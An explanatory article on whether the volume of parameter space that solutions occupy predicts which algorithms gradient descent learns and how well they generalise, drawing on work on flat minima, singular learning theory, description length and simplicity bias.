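# Basin size in parameter space as a predictor of which algorithms gradient descent learns

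## What is claimed, and what counts as a basin

Basin size is a proposed explanation for which algorithms a neural network learns. A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, and many settings of those numbers fit the same training data while carrying out different computations. According to the volume hypothesis, training tends to end in the kind of computation that the most settings implement. The proposal also includes the claim that this kind of computation tends to do well on new data.

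Each point in parameter space is one complete setting of a network's weights and biases, so a network with a million parameters has a million-dimensional parameter space. The loss is a number attached to each point, low when the network gets the training examples right. For a classifier, it is usually the average of −log *p* over the training examples, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Training starts from a random point, drawn from the initialisation distribution, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the path noisy.

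A network generalises if it is also accurate on test data, meaning examples not used in training, and fitting the training data does not guarantee this. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained two classifiers on the 50,000 small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each had several times more parameters than there were training images, and each classified all of those images correctly. On test images, the neural network scored 92%, while a linear model working from pixels and products of pixels scored 49%. The same group showed that neural networks have bad solutions too, by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on extra images. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training gave 97.1% test accuracy and the altered loss gave 28.2%, although both networks had the same architecture and fit the training set perfectly.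 Both are interpolating solutions, meaning weight settings that fit every training example, so training accuracy cannot explain why ordinary training finds the one that generalises.

A network sometimes switches from one kind of solution to another during a single training run. In grokking, test accuracy rises suddenly long after the network has fitted its training data. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes how Nanda and colleagues divided such a run on a simple arithmetic task into three phases: the network memorises the examples, then builds the circuit for a general rule, then removes the memorised part.

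### Functions and algorithms

A function is a network's input-output behaviour, and an algorithm is the internal computation that produces it. Small networks can learn to add numbers as on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), and can do the same for other moduli. Some use what *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the Clock algorithm, which represents each number as an angle and adds the two angles to get the angle of the answer. The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two numbers' points on the circle, and works out the answer from the line through the centre on which the average lies. Both algorithms give the right sum, so they compute the same function, but which one a network learns changes sharply as the architecture varies.

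It is debatable whether Clock and Pizza are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks of each type and found the same abstract procedure in both, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On that view, Clock and Pizza differ only in low-level detail. Measuring how much parameter space an algorithm occupies therefore requires first choosing a level of description. Most measurements avoid this choice by grouping parameters by the function they compute, or by something coarser such as test accuracy. They cannot distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every input, so their results apply to algorithms only when the algorithms' outputs differ on some input.

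### The three links

The full claim is a chain of three statements:

- Algorithms differ in how much of parameter space they occupy.
- SGD ends in each kind of solution roughly in proportion to the space it occupies.
- The solutions that occupy more space generalise better.

Each of these claims can fail on its own. The claim about size fails for polynomials of fixed degree, because every setting of the coefficients gives a different function, so no function takes up more of parameter space than another. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post about one researcher's work on these questions, gives polynomials as an example of a model in which simple functions do not dominate parameter space. If networks were like that, there would be no differences in size for the claims about SGD and generalisation to apply to.

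Basin size might also have little effect on where training ends. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, suspect that this happens to some degree with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each parameter separately. The extreme case is natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the function, regardless of how far the weights move. Simple functions would still fill more of the parameter space and generalise better, but the optimiser would have a much weaker tendency to reach them. This is a conjecture, but *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis can fail in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network whose layers are matrices multiplied together. When the model is wide compared with its depth, good generalisation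 requires gradient descent and volume alone is not enough, so size also fails to predict generalisation. When the model is deep compared with its width, the volume hypothesis holds.

Finally, even when regions differ in size and training favours the large ones, the large regions can still generalise badly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of a handwritten-digit dataset, from a small fraction to all of it. They then measured the size of the region around each solution, using the loss on the small fraction alone. The networks trained on little data were in larger regions and generalised far worse than the others.

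The names do not correspond consistently to the links. Fan and colleagues call the statement about generalisation the flat minima hypothesis and reserve "volume hypothesis" for the statement about training. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define the volume hypothesis as the claim that, among weights with zero training error, the regions with low test error are large. They note that other recent papers use the term differently. A result that supports one version may provide no evidence about another.

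### Three things called a basin

The word "basin" on its own means a connected region of parameter space around a solution where the training loss stays below a chosen threshold. Huang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1. Because the definition uses only training loss, one basin can hold networks that behave very differently on new data. In grokking, for example, Fan and colleagues note that test loss changes dramatically along a path where training loss stays low throughout. If that whole path lies in one basin, the basin contains both the memorising algorithm and the general one, and its volume can't be attributed to either alone.

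In some other cases, basins do correspond to behaviour. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) studied language models that started from the same pretrained weights and were then trained further on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. The models fell into a small set of basins, and those in the same basin tended to use the same strategy on data unlike the training data.

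A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends in a given basin. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, borrowed the term from the study of dynamical systems. They trained two networks on standard image tasks from four kinds of random initialisation, six runs each, and every run converged to a solution that generalised. They inferred that the basins of attraction of good solutions fill nearly all of the space. The inference is reasonable, but it is nearly circular as an explanation, because if a starting point fully determines where training ends, the probability of ending in a basin is by definition the share of starting points in its basin of attraction.

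An informative claim has to link the share of parameter space from which training reaches a solution to something measurable without running the training, such as the size of the low-loss region around that solution. Wu and colleagues tried to do this using the curvature of the loss around a solution. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the post *information loss greater than basin flatness* uses dimension instead, proposing that, all else being equal, training should reach a set of solutions with more dimensions from a larger part of the space. Both proposals are plausible, but neither follows from the definitions, because training could reach a small low-loss region from a large part of the space.

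The third meaning of "basin" is a region of weights that produce nearly identical behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and ask how far its weights can move before its outputs change noticeably. They compare outputs by KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and usually require the average over a set of inputs to stay below 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). They count only the part of the region that straight lines from the trained network can reach, and they call its measure the local volume. The definition does not use correct labels. Such a region fits the idea of "one function" much better than a low-loss region does, but it is less closely connected to training, because SGD responds to the loss.

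### Width, volume and number

If two basins have the same shape but one is twice as wide along each of *N* directions, the wider one has 2^*N* times the volume. In two dimensions that is only a factor of four. The network that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 269,722 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet doubling a basin's width in every direction in its parameter space multiplies the volume by about 10^81,194. Widening the basin by 1% in every direction multiplies it by more than 10^1,165.

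This is why plots of the loss around good and bad solutions can mislead. They show two dimensions, in which the good basin looks only somewhat wider. On the house-number task, the same authors estimated that basins around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. With 269,722 parameters, a basin only about 9% wider in every direction would be larger by that much. A randomly chosen point would practically never land in the smaller basin.

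The chance that random search finds a given kind of solution, though, depends on the total volume of all the basins of that kind, and any one basin is only part of that total. A thousand basins, each a hundredth the size of a rival, together have ten times its volume. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) compared total volume with local flatness on image classification. It measured the total as the probability that random weights produce a given function. The logarithm of that probability tracked test error robustly, even where rescaling the weights had made local flatness useless as a predictor. This suggests that local measures reflect the total only imperfectly.

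The distinction could also reconcile the volume hypothesis with some results that seem to contradict it. In two tasks, separating the points of a spiral and modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues found that training sometimes ended in a basin smaller than others that fitted the same data. They point out that volume could still be deciding the outcome if there are enough small basins of the kind that training found. They are right, so measuring one basin of each kind cannot by itself refute or establish the hypothesis. This explanation becomes less plausible as the difference in volume grows, since offsetting a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude would take about 10^10,000 small basins. It is easier to believe for those two tasks, where the differences were relatively small and the estimates variable.

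### From flat minima to the volume hypothesis

The oldest version of the idea concerns only generalisation. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and every setting yields almost the same function. They argued from the minimum description length principle, which says that a model that fits the data should generalise better if it takes fewer bits to describe. Weights in a wide region can be rounded coarsely, so they take fewer bits. They wrote an algorithm to search for such regions instead of relying on ordinary training to find them, and reported that it beat ordinary backpropagation on tasks that included predicting the German stock index. Later work often measured flatness by how slowly the loss rises around a solution. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* objected in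 2017 that one can change this measure at will by rescaling the weights, without changing the function.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied the whole map from parameters to functions rather than the neighbourhood of one solution. They drew random weights for a small network with seven binary inputs, counted how often each function appeared, and estimated that the probabilities spanned 39 orders of magnitude, with simple functions the most probable. They objected that the argument about basins of attraction did not explain why solutions differ so much in volume. To extend their own account from random weights to trained ones, they assumed that SGD samples the zero-error region "close to uniformly". They tested this assumption on the same small network and found close agreement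 with some scatter, which is promising but far from settles whether it holds for large networks.

Huang and colleagues then added the argument from dimension. They also trained one network with 13 different optimisers, two of which did not use the gradient, and all 13 resulting networks generalised far better than the linear model. They therefore attributed generalisation more to the geometry of the loss than to any particular optimiser.

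The name "volume hypothesis" comes from *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), by Chiang, Ni and colleagues. Deep learning theorists had mostly explained generalisation by implicit bias, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training procedure and not from the loss. Chiang and colleagues proposed that differences in the volume of parameter space that solutions occupy could explain it instead. They supported this with guess and check, which draws random weights until one setting fits the training data. On very small training sets, it did about as well as SGD in their experiments, though later work disputes the comparison.

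Pakman and colleagues accept much of this picture but deny that volume is the fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the training set, so they consider the claim that generalising solutions have large volume either ill-defined or a tautology. They treat volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions.

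### A strong and a weak version

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong and a weaker version of the hypothesis, which differ in how closely SGD must follow volume. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, with the initialisation distribution as the prior density ρ(θ) over weight settings θ and the loss *L*(θ) as the negative log-likelihood. The probability density of ending at θ is then proportional to ρ(θ)exp(−*L*(θ)). Settings with the same loss and prior density are equally likely outcomes, so among them one kind of solution can come up more often than another only by occupying more volume.

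They think this is probably false for real networks, and a simple bowl-shaped loss shows why. Gradient descent without noise shrinks the spread of outcomes exponentially along each direction, at a rate set by the curvature, so the spread shrinks much sooner in steep directions than in shallow ones. The posterior's spread falls only with the square root of the curvature. Adding noise of equal strength in all directions would make the two match, given enough time, but the noise in SGD is stronger where the loss is steeper.

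The weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis, applies only to which basin training ends in, not to the distribution of outcomes inside it. Under this hypothesis, the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior measure of the larger region that contains it. Scherlis and Belrose use "basin" here to mean the basin of attraction, which is everything that flows towards the low-loss region, so for training without noise the weak version is true almost by definition.

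An appendix to their paper has a formulation that could turn out false. Let *A* and *B* be two regions of equally low training loss, say one of networks that generalise and one of networks that do not, and let μ₀ be the initialisation distribution. Then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\text{mean density in } A}{\text{mean density in } B}$$

where the density at a point is how much more likely training has made that point than it was at initialisation. Before training the density is 1 everywhere and volume decides everything. Under the strong version the density term is zero again at the end. The restricted claim is that the volume term is still the larger of the two when training stops. SGD may then favour some solutions for reasons unrelated to volume, even by enormous factors, provided that the difference in volume is more enormous still. Scherlis and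 Belrose estimated local volumes and left the density term unmeasured. They suggest that future work estimate the measure of the starting points that lead to a given trained behaviour, which would put a number on it.

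## Why some algorithms occupy more of parameter space than others

A region of parameter space is large when the weights can move a long way, in many directions, without changing the network's outputs. This freedom is called degeneracy. Some of it comes from the architecture. In a transformer, for example, certain pairs of weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other has no effect. This kind of degeneracy is present at nearly every setting of the weights, so it cannot explain why one algorithm takes up more space than another. The explanation must come from degeneracy that depends on what the network computes.

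Unused units are the simplest reason some functions occupy more of parameter space than others. Suppose a function of 100 inputs needs only three hidden units and the network has 1,000. If the outgoing weights of the 997 spare units are zero, their 99,700 incoming weights can take any values. A function that needs all 1,000 units leaves none of those weights free. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues built a proof on this observation in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024).

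Units that the network does use can also leave weights free. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three ways this happens:

- The activations (outputs) of a layer's units can be linearly dependent. If one unit's activation always equals the sum of two others, the next layer can read the same quantity from either source, in any mixture.
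- The same can happen in the backward direction. If the final output responds to only a few combinations of a layer's units, small weight changes that leave those combinations alone have no effect.
- Several rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, can switch on for exactly the same training examples. They then act as one linear map on those examples, and many divisions of the weights among them give the same result.

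Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect the list to be complete, but in each case listed, an algorithm that uses fewer distinct intermediate quantities leaves more weights free.

### Counting free directions

Hebbar (2022) proposed in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that training reaches higher-dimensional sets of solutions from more of parameter space, and explained why some sets have more dimensions. If a network with *N* parameters θ outputs a single number *f*(θ, *x*) and is trained on *k* examples, with *k* smaller than *N*, a solution must satisfy *k* equations, *f*(θ, *x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ. Each equation normally removes one dimension, leaving a set of solutions of dimension *N* − *k*.

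For each training input, the gradient *g*ᵢ lists how fast the output on that input changes with each parameter. Let *G* be the *N* × *k* matrix with these gradients as its columns. Its rank is the number of independent columns. When the weights move along the solution set in some direction *v*, no output on a training input changes, so *g*ᵢ · *v* = 0 for every *i*. Every direction inside the set is therefore perpendicular to all the gradients, which gives

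$$\dim(\text{solution set}) \le N - \operatorname{rank}(G)$$

The set can exceed *N* − *k* dimensions only where the gradients are linearly dependent.

According to Hebbar, dependence usually arises because the network discards information. If some layer has identical activations for *m* different inputs, everything after that layer is also identical, so the gradients for those inputs can differ only in the entries for earlier weights. With *P* earlier weights, the *m* gradients span at most *P* + 1 dimensions, however large *m* is. The effect is stronger when ReLUs erase the differences between the inputs, because a unit that is off passes no gradient back, so the entries for earlier weights tend to be zero too.

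For example, let a network with one hidden unit compute *f*(*x*) = *v* · max(0, *wx* + *b*) + *c*, and let the training inputs 1 and 2 both have the label 1. With four parameters and two training inputs, the solution set normally has 4 − 2 = 2 dimensions. If the hidden unit is off for both inputs, the output is *c*, so the two gradients are identical and *G* has rank 1. The solution set then has three dimensions, because *c* must equal 1 while *w*, *b* and *v* can take any values that keep the unit off.

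When the unit is on for both inputs, with *w* = 0 and *v* nonzero, the hidden activation is *b* in both cases, so the layer again discards the difference between the inputs. But the gradients still differ in their entry for *w*, and the solution set has only two dimensions. The bound is only an upper limit, and the solution set falls short of it where *v* and *w* are both zero. The gradients coincide there, so the bound is three dimensions, but the outputs agree only when *vw* = 0, so the solutions form two crossing surfaces of two dimensions each.

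For squared error, a low rank of *G* also implies flatness. At a perfect fit, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) equals 2*GG*ᵀ, because its other term is proportional to the remaining errors, which are zero. If *G* has low rank, the loss therefore has zero curvature in many directions.

Spencer Becker-Kahn questioned several steps of the argument in comments on Hebbar's post. The dimension count is the submersion theorem, a standard fact about smooth functions, and Becker-Kahn would be surprised if such general facts led to a non-trivial observation about deep learning. The link to the Hessian also needs more assumptions than the post stated. Hebbar replied that the two ranks match at a perfect fit for squared error, and for the usual classification loss if one treats the probabilities as the outputs.

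Becker-Kahn also worried that "information loss" might be little more than another name for a low-rank *G*. This concern does not apply to Hebbar's definition, which refers to activations at a middle layer. The one-unit network with *w* = 0 discards information by that definition, yet *G* keeps its full rank. But the example also weakens Hebbar's argument, since it means that discarding information makes extra dimensions more likely without guaranteeing them.

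Early experiments gave little support for using dimension to predict where training ends. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, Hebbar found that dimension was a weak predictor of which solution training would reach. *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, a post about an eight-day project, describes 150 training runs for each of several small networks on the XOR task, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The project members expected nearly all runs to end in solution sets of the highest possible dimension, but the most common dimension was slightly lower, and the highest became rarer as the networks grew wider.

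A lower-dimensional kind of solution could still occupy more volume, for at least two reasons. First, swapping hidden units turns one solution into another, and the lower-dimensional kind may have many more such copies. Hebbar considers the number of separate sets of solutions the most important factor missing from the argument based on dimension. Second, as Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in the comments, dimension doesn't account for how steep the basin is in the directions that are not free. Suppose the loss threshold is 10⁻⁶ and each weight ranges from −1 to 1. Freeing a direction in which the loss was *w*² makes the basin a thousand times wider in that direction, while lowering the curvature by 20% in each of 100 directions multiplies the volume by about 70,000.

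### How fast volume shrinks

*Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, another forum post, objects to measuring breadth by the Hessian because, at a perfect fit, the Hessian contains no information about the network beyond the gradients in *G*. Researchers already study those gradients through the neural tangent kernel, *G*ᵀ*G*, which describes how a small training step on one example changes the output on another. The objection is sound as far as curvature goes. For squared error, *GG*ᵀ and *G*ᵀ*G* have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the list of curvatures summarizes the kernel but omits which outputs change together.

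A commenter replied that curvature is the wrong measure of breadth and pointed to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The losses *w*⁴ and *w*⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum, but the interval with loss below 10⁻⁶ has length 0.063 for *w*⁴ and 0.2 for *w*⁶. Volume therefore depends on features of the loss that neither the Hessian nor the kernel contains.

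Let *V*(ε) be the volume of the settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum's. Watanabe's central result covers analytic losses, which are losses that equal their own Taylor series near each point. As ε goes to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where *c* is a constant and *m*, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, named the exponent λ the local learning coefficient (LLC). A lower LLC means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the threshold tightens. In an ordinary bowl with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2 and the curvature affects only *c*. If *N*_free of the *N* parameters have no effect and the loss is quadratic in the rest, λ is (*N* − *N*_free)/2. In that case 2λ is the number of parameters that matter.

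Losses with two parameters, *a* and *b*, show the differences. Each parameter ranges from −1 to 1, so the whole square has area 4.

| Loss | Area with loss below 10⁻⁶ | Area with loss below 10⁻¹² | λ | *m* | Half the Hessian's rank at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a*² | 0.004 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *a*²*b*² | 0.032 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
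| *a*²*b*⁴ | 0.25 | 0.008 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

For *a*² + *b*², the low-loss region is a disc of radius 0.001. For *a*², where *b* has no effect, it is a strip 0.002 wide and 2 long. For *a*²*b*², the loss is low whenever either parameter is near zero, so the region is a cross, like the crossing surfaces in the one-unit network. Its area is 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). This is eight times the area of one strip at the first threshold and fifteen times at the second, whereas two strips would give at most twice the area. The extra area comes from the cross's arms widening towards the centre, which is the effect of the multiplicity. Half the Hessian's rank is only a lower limit on λ. In the last two rows it is zero, and treating it as λ itself would suggest that the volume does not shrink at all.

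Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the minimum. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which alters *c* but not the exponent. The objection that rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum look sharp therefore doesn't apply to the LLC.

The learning coefficient's weakness is that it describes how volume scales as the loss approaches zero, a limit that training never reaches. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a loss *c*²*w*² + *w*⁴ with a small constant *c*. If *c* is 0.01, the quadratic term matters only once the loss is below about 10⁻⁸. Above that, the volume scales with an exponent of 1/4, as if the term were absent, and below it the exponent is 1/2. They propose using the exponent at a chosen loss scale, but say that choosing the scale is an open problem.

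The constant factor in a basin's volume also matters at any finite scale. A basin of volume 1000ε is larger than one of volume √ε until ε falls below 10⁻⁶, even though the √ε basin has the lower LLC. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself, including this constant, because they want to compare networks whose basins may have little else in common.

### Fit against simplicity as data grow

In Bayesian learning, the amount of data sets the loss scale that matters. Let *L* now be the average loss per example, and let there be *n* examples. The posterior weight of a region is the integral of exp(−*nL*(θ)) over it, weighted by the prior. Settings whose average loss is much more than 1/*n* above the minimum contribute almost nothing, and those within 1/*n* contribute almost fully. The weight of the region is therefore roughly exp(−*nL*) · *V*(1/*n*), with *L* taken at the minimum. Inserting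 the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy, a name from physics:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{constant}$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity.

Suppose a simple region has an LLC 10 lower than a complex one but a loss 0.01 higher per example, and the constant terms favour the complex region by 50. Ignoring multiplicities, the simple region's advantage is 10 log *n* − 0.01*n* − 50, which is negative for small datasets, becomes positive at about 180 examples, and turns negative again at about 3,000. So a simpler region can overtake a better-fitting one as data accumulate, but a fixed difference in loss per example eventually outweighs the difference in LLC, because *n* grows faster than log *n*. The simpler region stays ahead permanently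 only if it fits equally well.

Grokking looks like a case of equal fit, since the memorising and general solutions both have almost no training loss. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) analyse it in these terms in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, but warn against treating the dataset size *n* as training time. The theory describes how the posterior changes as the dataset grows, whereas grokking happens on a fixed dataset. The theory can therefore predict which basin a Bayesian learner would prefer, but not when SGD moves from one to the other. The commenter who defended the theory against the critic of basin broadness also conceded that real training is not Bayesian, but maintained that the Bayesian quantities are highly relevant to it.

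### Volume as description length

One explanation for why a larger region should do better on new data is that wide regions take fewer bits to describe. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave this explanation for flat minima, and two recent papers express it in terms of volume.

Scherlis and Belrose use the bits-back argument, which Hinton and van Camp published in 1993. A sender wants to transmit the training data to a receiver who knows the architecture and the initialisation distribution μ₀. Any setting in the region *A* will do, so the sender lets the bits of some unrelated message decide which one to send. The receiver can work those bits out afterwards, so they do not count towards the cost. The total length in bits is

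$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Unif}(A)\,\|\,\mu_0\big) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim \mathrm{Unif}(A)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(x_i)$$

where Unif(*A*) is the uniform distribution over the region and *p*_θ(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to example *i*. If μ₀ is itself uniform, the first term is just the logarithm of the whole space's volume divided by the region's. A region that fills 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space costs 100 bits, and doubling its volume saves one. With a Gaussian μ₀, the cost also rises with the region's distance from the origin.

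Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected description length to the LLC. In their code, the sender first picks a distribution from a finite grid and then encodes the data with it. The code length needed to name the distribution is the negative logarithm of the volume of weights that come within ε of it. A finer grid gives a better fit but smaller volumes, so each grid point needs a longer name. The best spacing is proportional to 1/*n*. They proved that the excess length, compared with a code based on the true distribution, is then λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* plus a bounded term. This is also the complexity part of the free energy.

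They also tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed the models at many points in training, by storing the weights less precisely and by other methods, and measured how far each could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated LLCs could be compressed less. For reduced precision, the relation was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true LLC of models this large, so the agreement is useful evidence that the estimates track something real.

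However, description length doesn't fully explain generalisation. The architecture and the initialisation distribution define the code, so a large region has a short description by construction. *Broad Basins and Data Compression* says this makes its own version of the argument "kind of" vacuous, and concludes that the real problem is to understand the prior that the architecture implies. A full explanation also needs a reason why short descriptions in this code should predict new data.

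### Counting candidates

Buzaglo and colleagues explain why guess and check is likely to find a function that generalizes. Let *p* be the probability that random weights compute exactly the correct function. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction η of inputs fits *n* random examples with probability below e^(−ηn). Guess and check tries at most about 1/*p* functions before it finds a correct one, and it draws them without looking at the data. The chance that any of them fits the examples despite being wrong on more than η of inputs is therefore at most about e^(−ηn)/*p*, which becomes small once *n* exceeds log(1/*p*)/η.

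This is the textbook bound for choosing from a finite list of hypotheses, with log(1/*p*) in the place of the logarithm of the list's length. The size of the network does not appear in it directly. Their precise version guarantees an error below η, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

$$n > \frac{\log(1/p) + 3\log(2/\delta)}{\eta}$$

Unused units keep log(1/*p*) small. Suppose each weight in the earlier network, with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, takes one of 256 values, including zero, with equal probability. To copy a correct network with three hidden units, random weights must match its 303 weights and set the outgoing weights of the other 997 units to zero. That fixes 1,300 of the 101,000 weights, so *p* is at least 256⁻¹³⁰⁰. About 72,000 examples then guarantee an error below 10% with 99% probability. The classical bound, which counts every weight, would require 5.6 million.

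The theorem also implies that once *n* is large enough, networks that fit the training data but have a high error make up only a small share, by volume, of all those that fit, and the bound on that share falls exponentially with *n*. This holds if a small network can compute the correct labels. If the true function needs most of the large network's weights, *p* is tiny and the guarantee requires about as many examples as the classical one.

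Valle Pérez and colleagues had used a related bound that replaces *p* with the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. That probability is at least *p*, since a correct network always fits. Their bound covers the average error of random networks that fit, whereas Buzaglo and colleagues' result holds with high probability for a single draw. Both results concern the total volume of many regions, and they apply to trained networks only if training also samples roughly by volume.

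### Why random networks compute simple functions

The counting argument moves the question to *p*: why should the functions that people want networks to learn have a large share of parameter space? Valle Pérez and colleagues answered with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

where *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights compute the function *f*. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the architecture, and K̃(*f*) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs *f*. The idea behind the bound is simple. Given the architecture, one can write a code that spends about log₂(1/*P*(*f*)) bits on each function. The architecture's own description is short, so a function with high probability has a short program.

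The bound implies that probable functions are simple, but it allows simple functions to be improbable, and it would hold even if every function were equally improbable. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives only the form a bias must take if there is one, and that experiments have to show that it exists. Besides testing the small network with seven binary inputs, they sampled random weights for a convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. More probable labellings were again simpler.

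In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) asked how strong the bias toward simple functions needs to be. The number of functions of complexity *K* grows like 2^*K*, so a learner picking at random among functions that fit the data would almost always pick a complex one. If *P*(*f*), the probability that random weights produce the function *f*, falls like 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel and random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often. They found roughly this pattern in a ten-layer network on the task with seven binary inputs.

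They then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. By their estimate, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they had most of the probability. They trained both versions to fit 64 of the 128 possible inputs. The version with the weaker bias made far more errors on the other 64 when the target was simple, and both versions did badly when it was very complex.

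This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Mingard and colleagues changed the bias and watched generalisation change with it. Wider initial weights also move the point where SGD starts, which could affect the result in other ways. But the researchers also used only the random-weight probabilities and the data to predict the complexities of the trained networks, and their predictions matched the main trends in SGD's results for both versions. Wider initial weights also increased test error on two standard image datasets, where the researchers could not do the full calculation. They expect SGD to contribute useful preferences beyond this bias, especially through the features that networks learn on large datasets.

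These experiments measure the complexity of a function's list of outputs, regardless of how a network computes them. This kind of simplicity bias therefore cannot favour one of two algorithms that compute the same function. Any preference between them must come from the degeneracy of the weights.

### Whether volume is a separate explanation

Pakman and colleagues accept the counting argument and treat volume as only a consequence of simplicity bias, which is the right order of explanation. Redundant weights give simple functions more volume before any data arrive, and those functions generalise when the target is also simple. Their charge that the volume claim is a tautology is less convincing, because Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of it that depends on a condition that can fail, whereas a tautology would be true under any condition.

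The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests, because *P*(*f*) is a volume, the share of parameter space, under the initialisation distribution, whose settings compute *f*. Simplicity bias adds the claim that this volume falls as complexity rises. Testing that claim requires choosing a measure of complexity, whereas estimating the volume does not. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures, including how well a standard compression method shortens the list of outputs and the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. All of them correlated with *P*(*f*), but they disagreed about some functions. It remains an open question which one best captures the regularities in real data.

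## How basin size is measured

Parameter space is too large to search exhaustively. For a network of 1,000 weights, a grid with ten values per weight has 10^1,000 points. Researchers therefore estimate basin size from a limited number of measurements, and a basin that is large by one method can be small by another.

### Curvature

The cheapest methods measure how the loss curves at the trained weights. The eigenvalues *h*₁, …, *h*_N of the Hessian are the curvatures along *N* perpendicular directions. Moving a distance *s* along direction *i* raises the loss by about ½*h*ᵢ*s*². Researchers usually reduce these curvatures to one number, in one of three ways:

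- The trace is their sum. The average curvature along random directions equals the trace divided by *N*, so a modest number of random directions gives a good estimate.
- The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. Multiplying a random vector by the Hessian again and again turns it towards that direction, and software can do this without writing out the whole matrix.
- Worst-case sharpness, which Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the largest rise in loss within a small ball around the solution, divided by one plus the loss at the solution. For a very small ball it depends only on the largest eigenvalue, the radius and the loss.

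Huang and colleagues explain why basin size might be related to generalisation. A small change to the weights moves the boundary between classes. If the training loss stays low after such changes, the boundary must lie well away from the training points, which makes errors on similar new points less likely.

None of the three numbers is a volume. If the loss is an exact quadratic bowl, the region within ε of the minimum is an ellipsoid with half-widths √(2ε/*h*ᵢ), and its volume is

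$$V(\varepsilon) = V_N\,\frac{(2\varepsilon)^{N/2}}{\sqrt{h_1 h_2 \cdots h_N}}$$

where *V*_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *N* dimensions. The volume depends on the product of the curvatures, which is the determinant of the Hessian, and the trace can be a poor guide to it. A bowl with curvatures 100 and 1 has the same trace as one with curvatures 50.5 and 50.5, but five times the area. The same difference in each of 1,000 pairs of directions multiplies to about 700 orders of magnitude.

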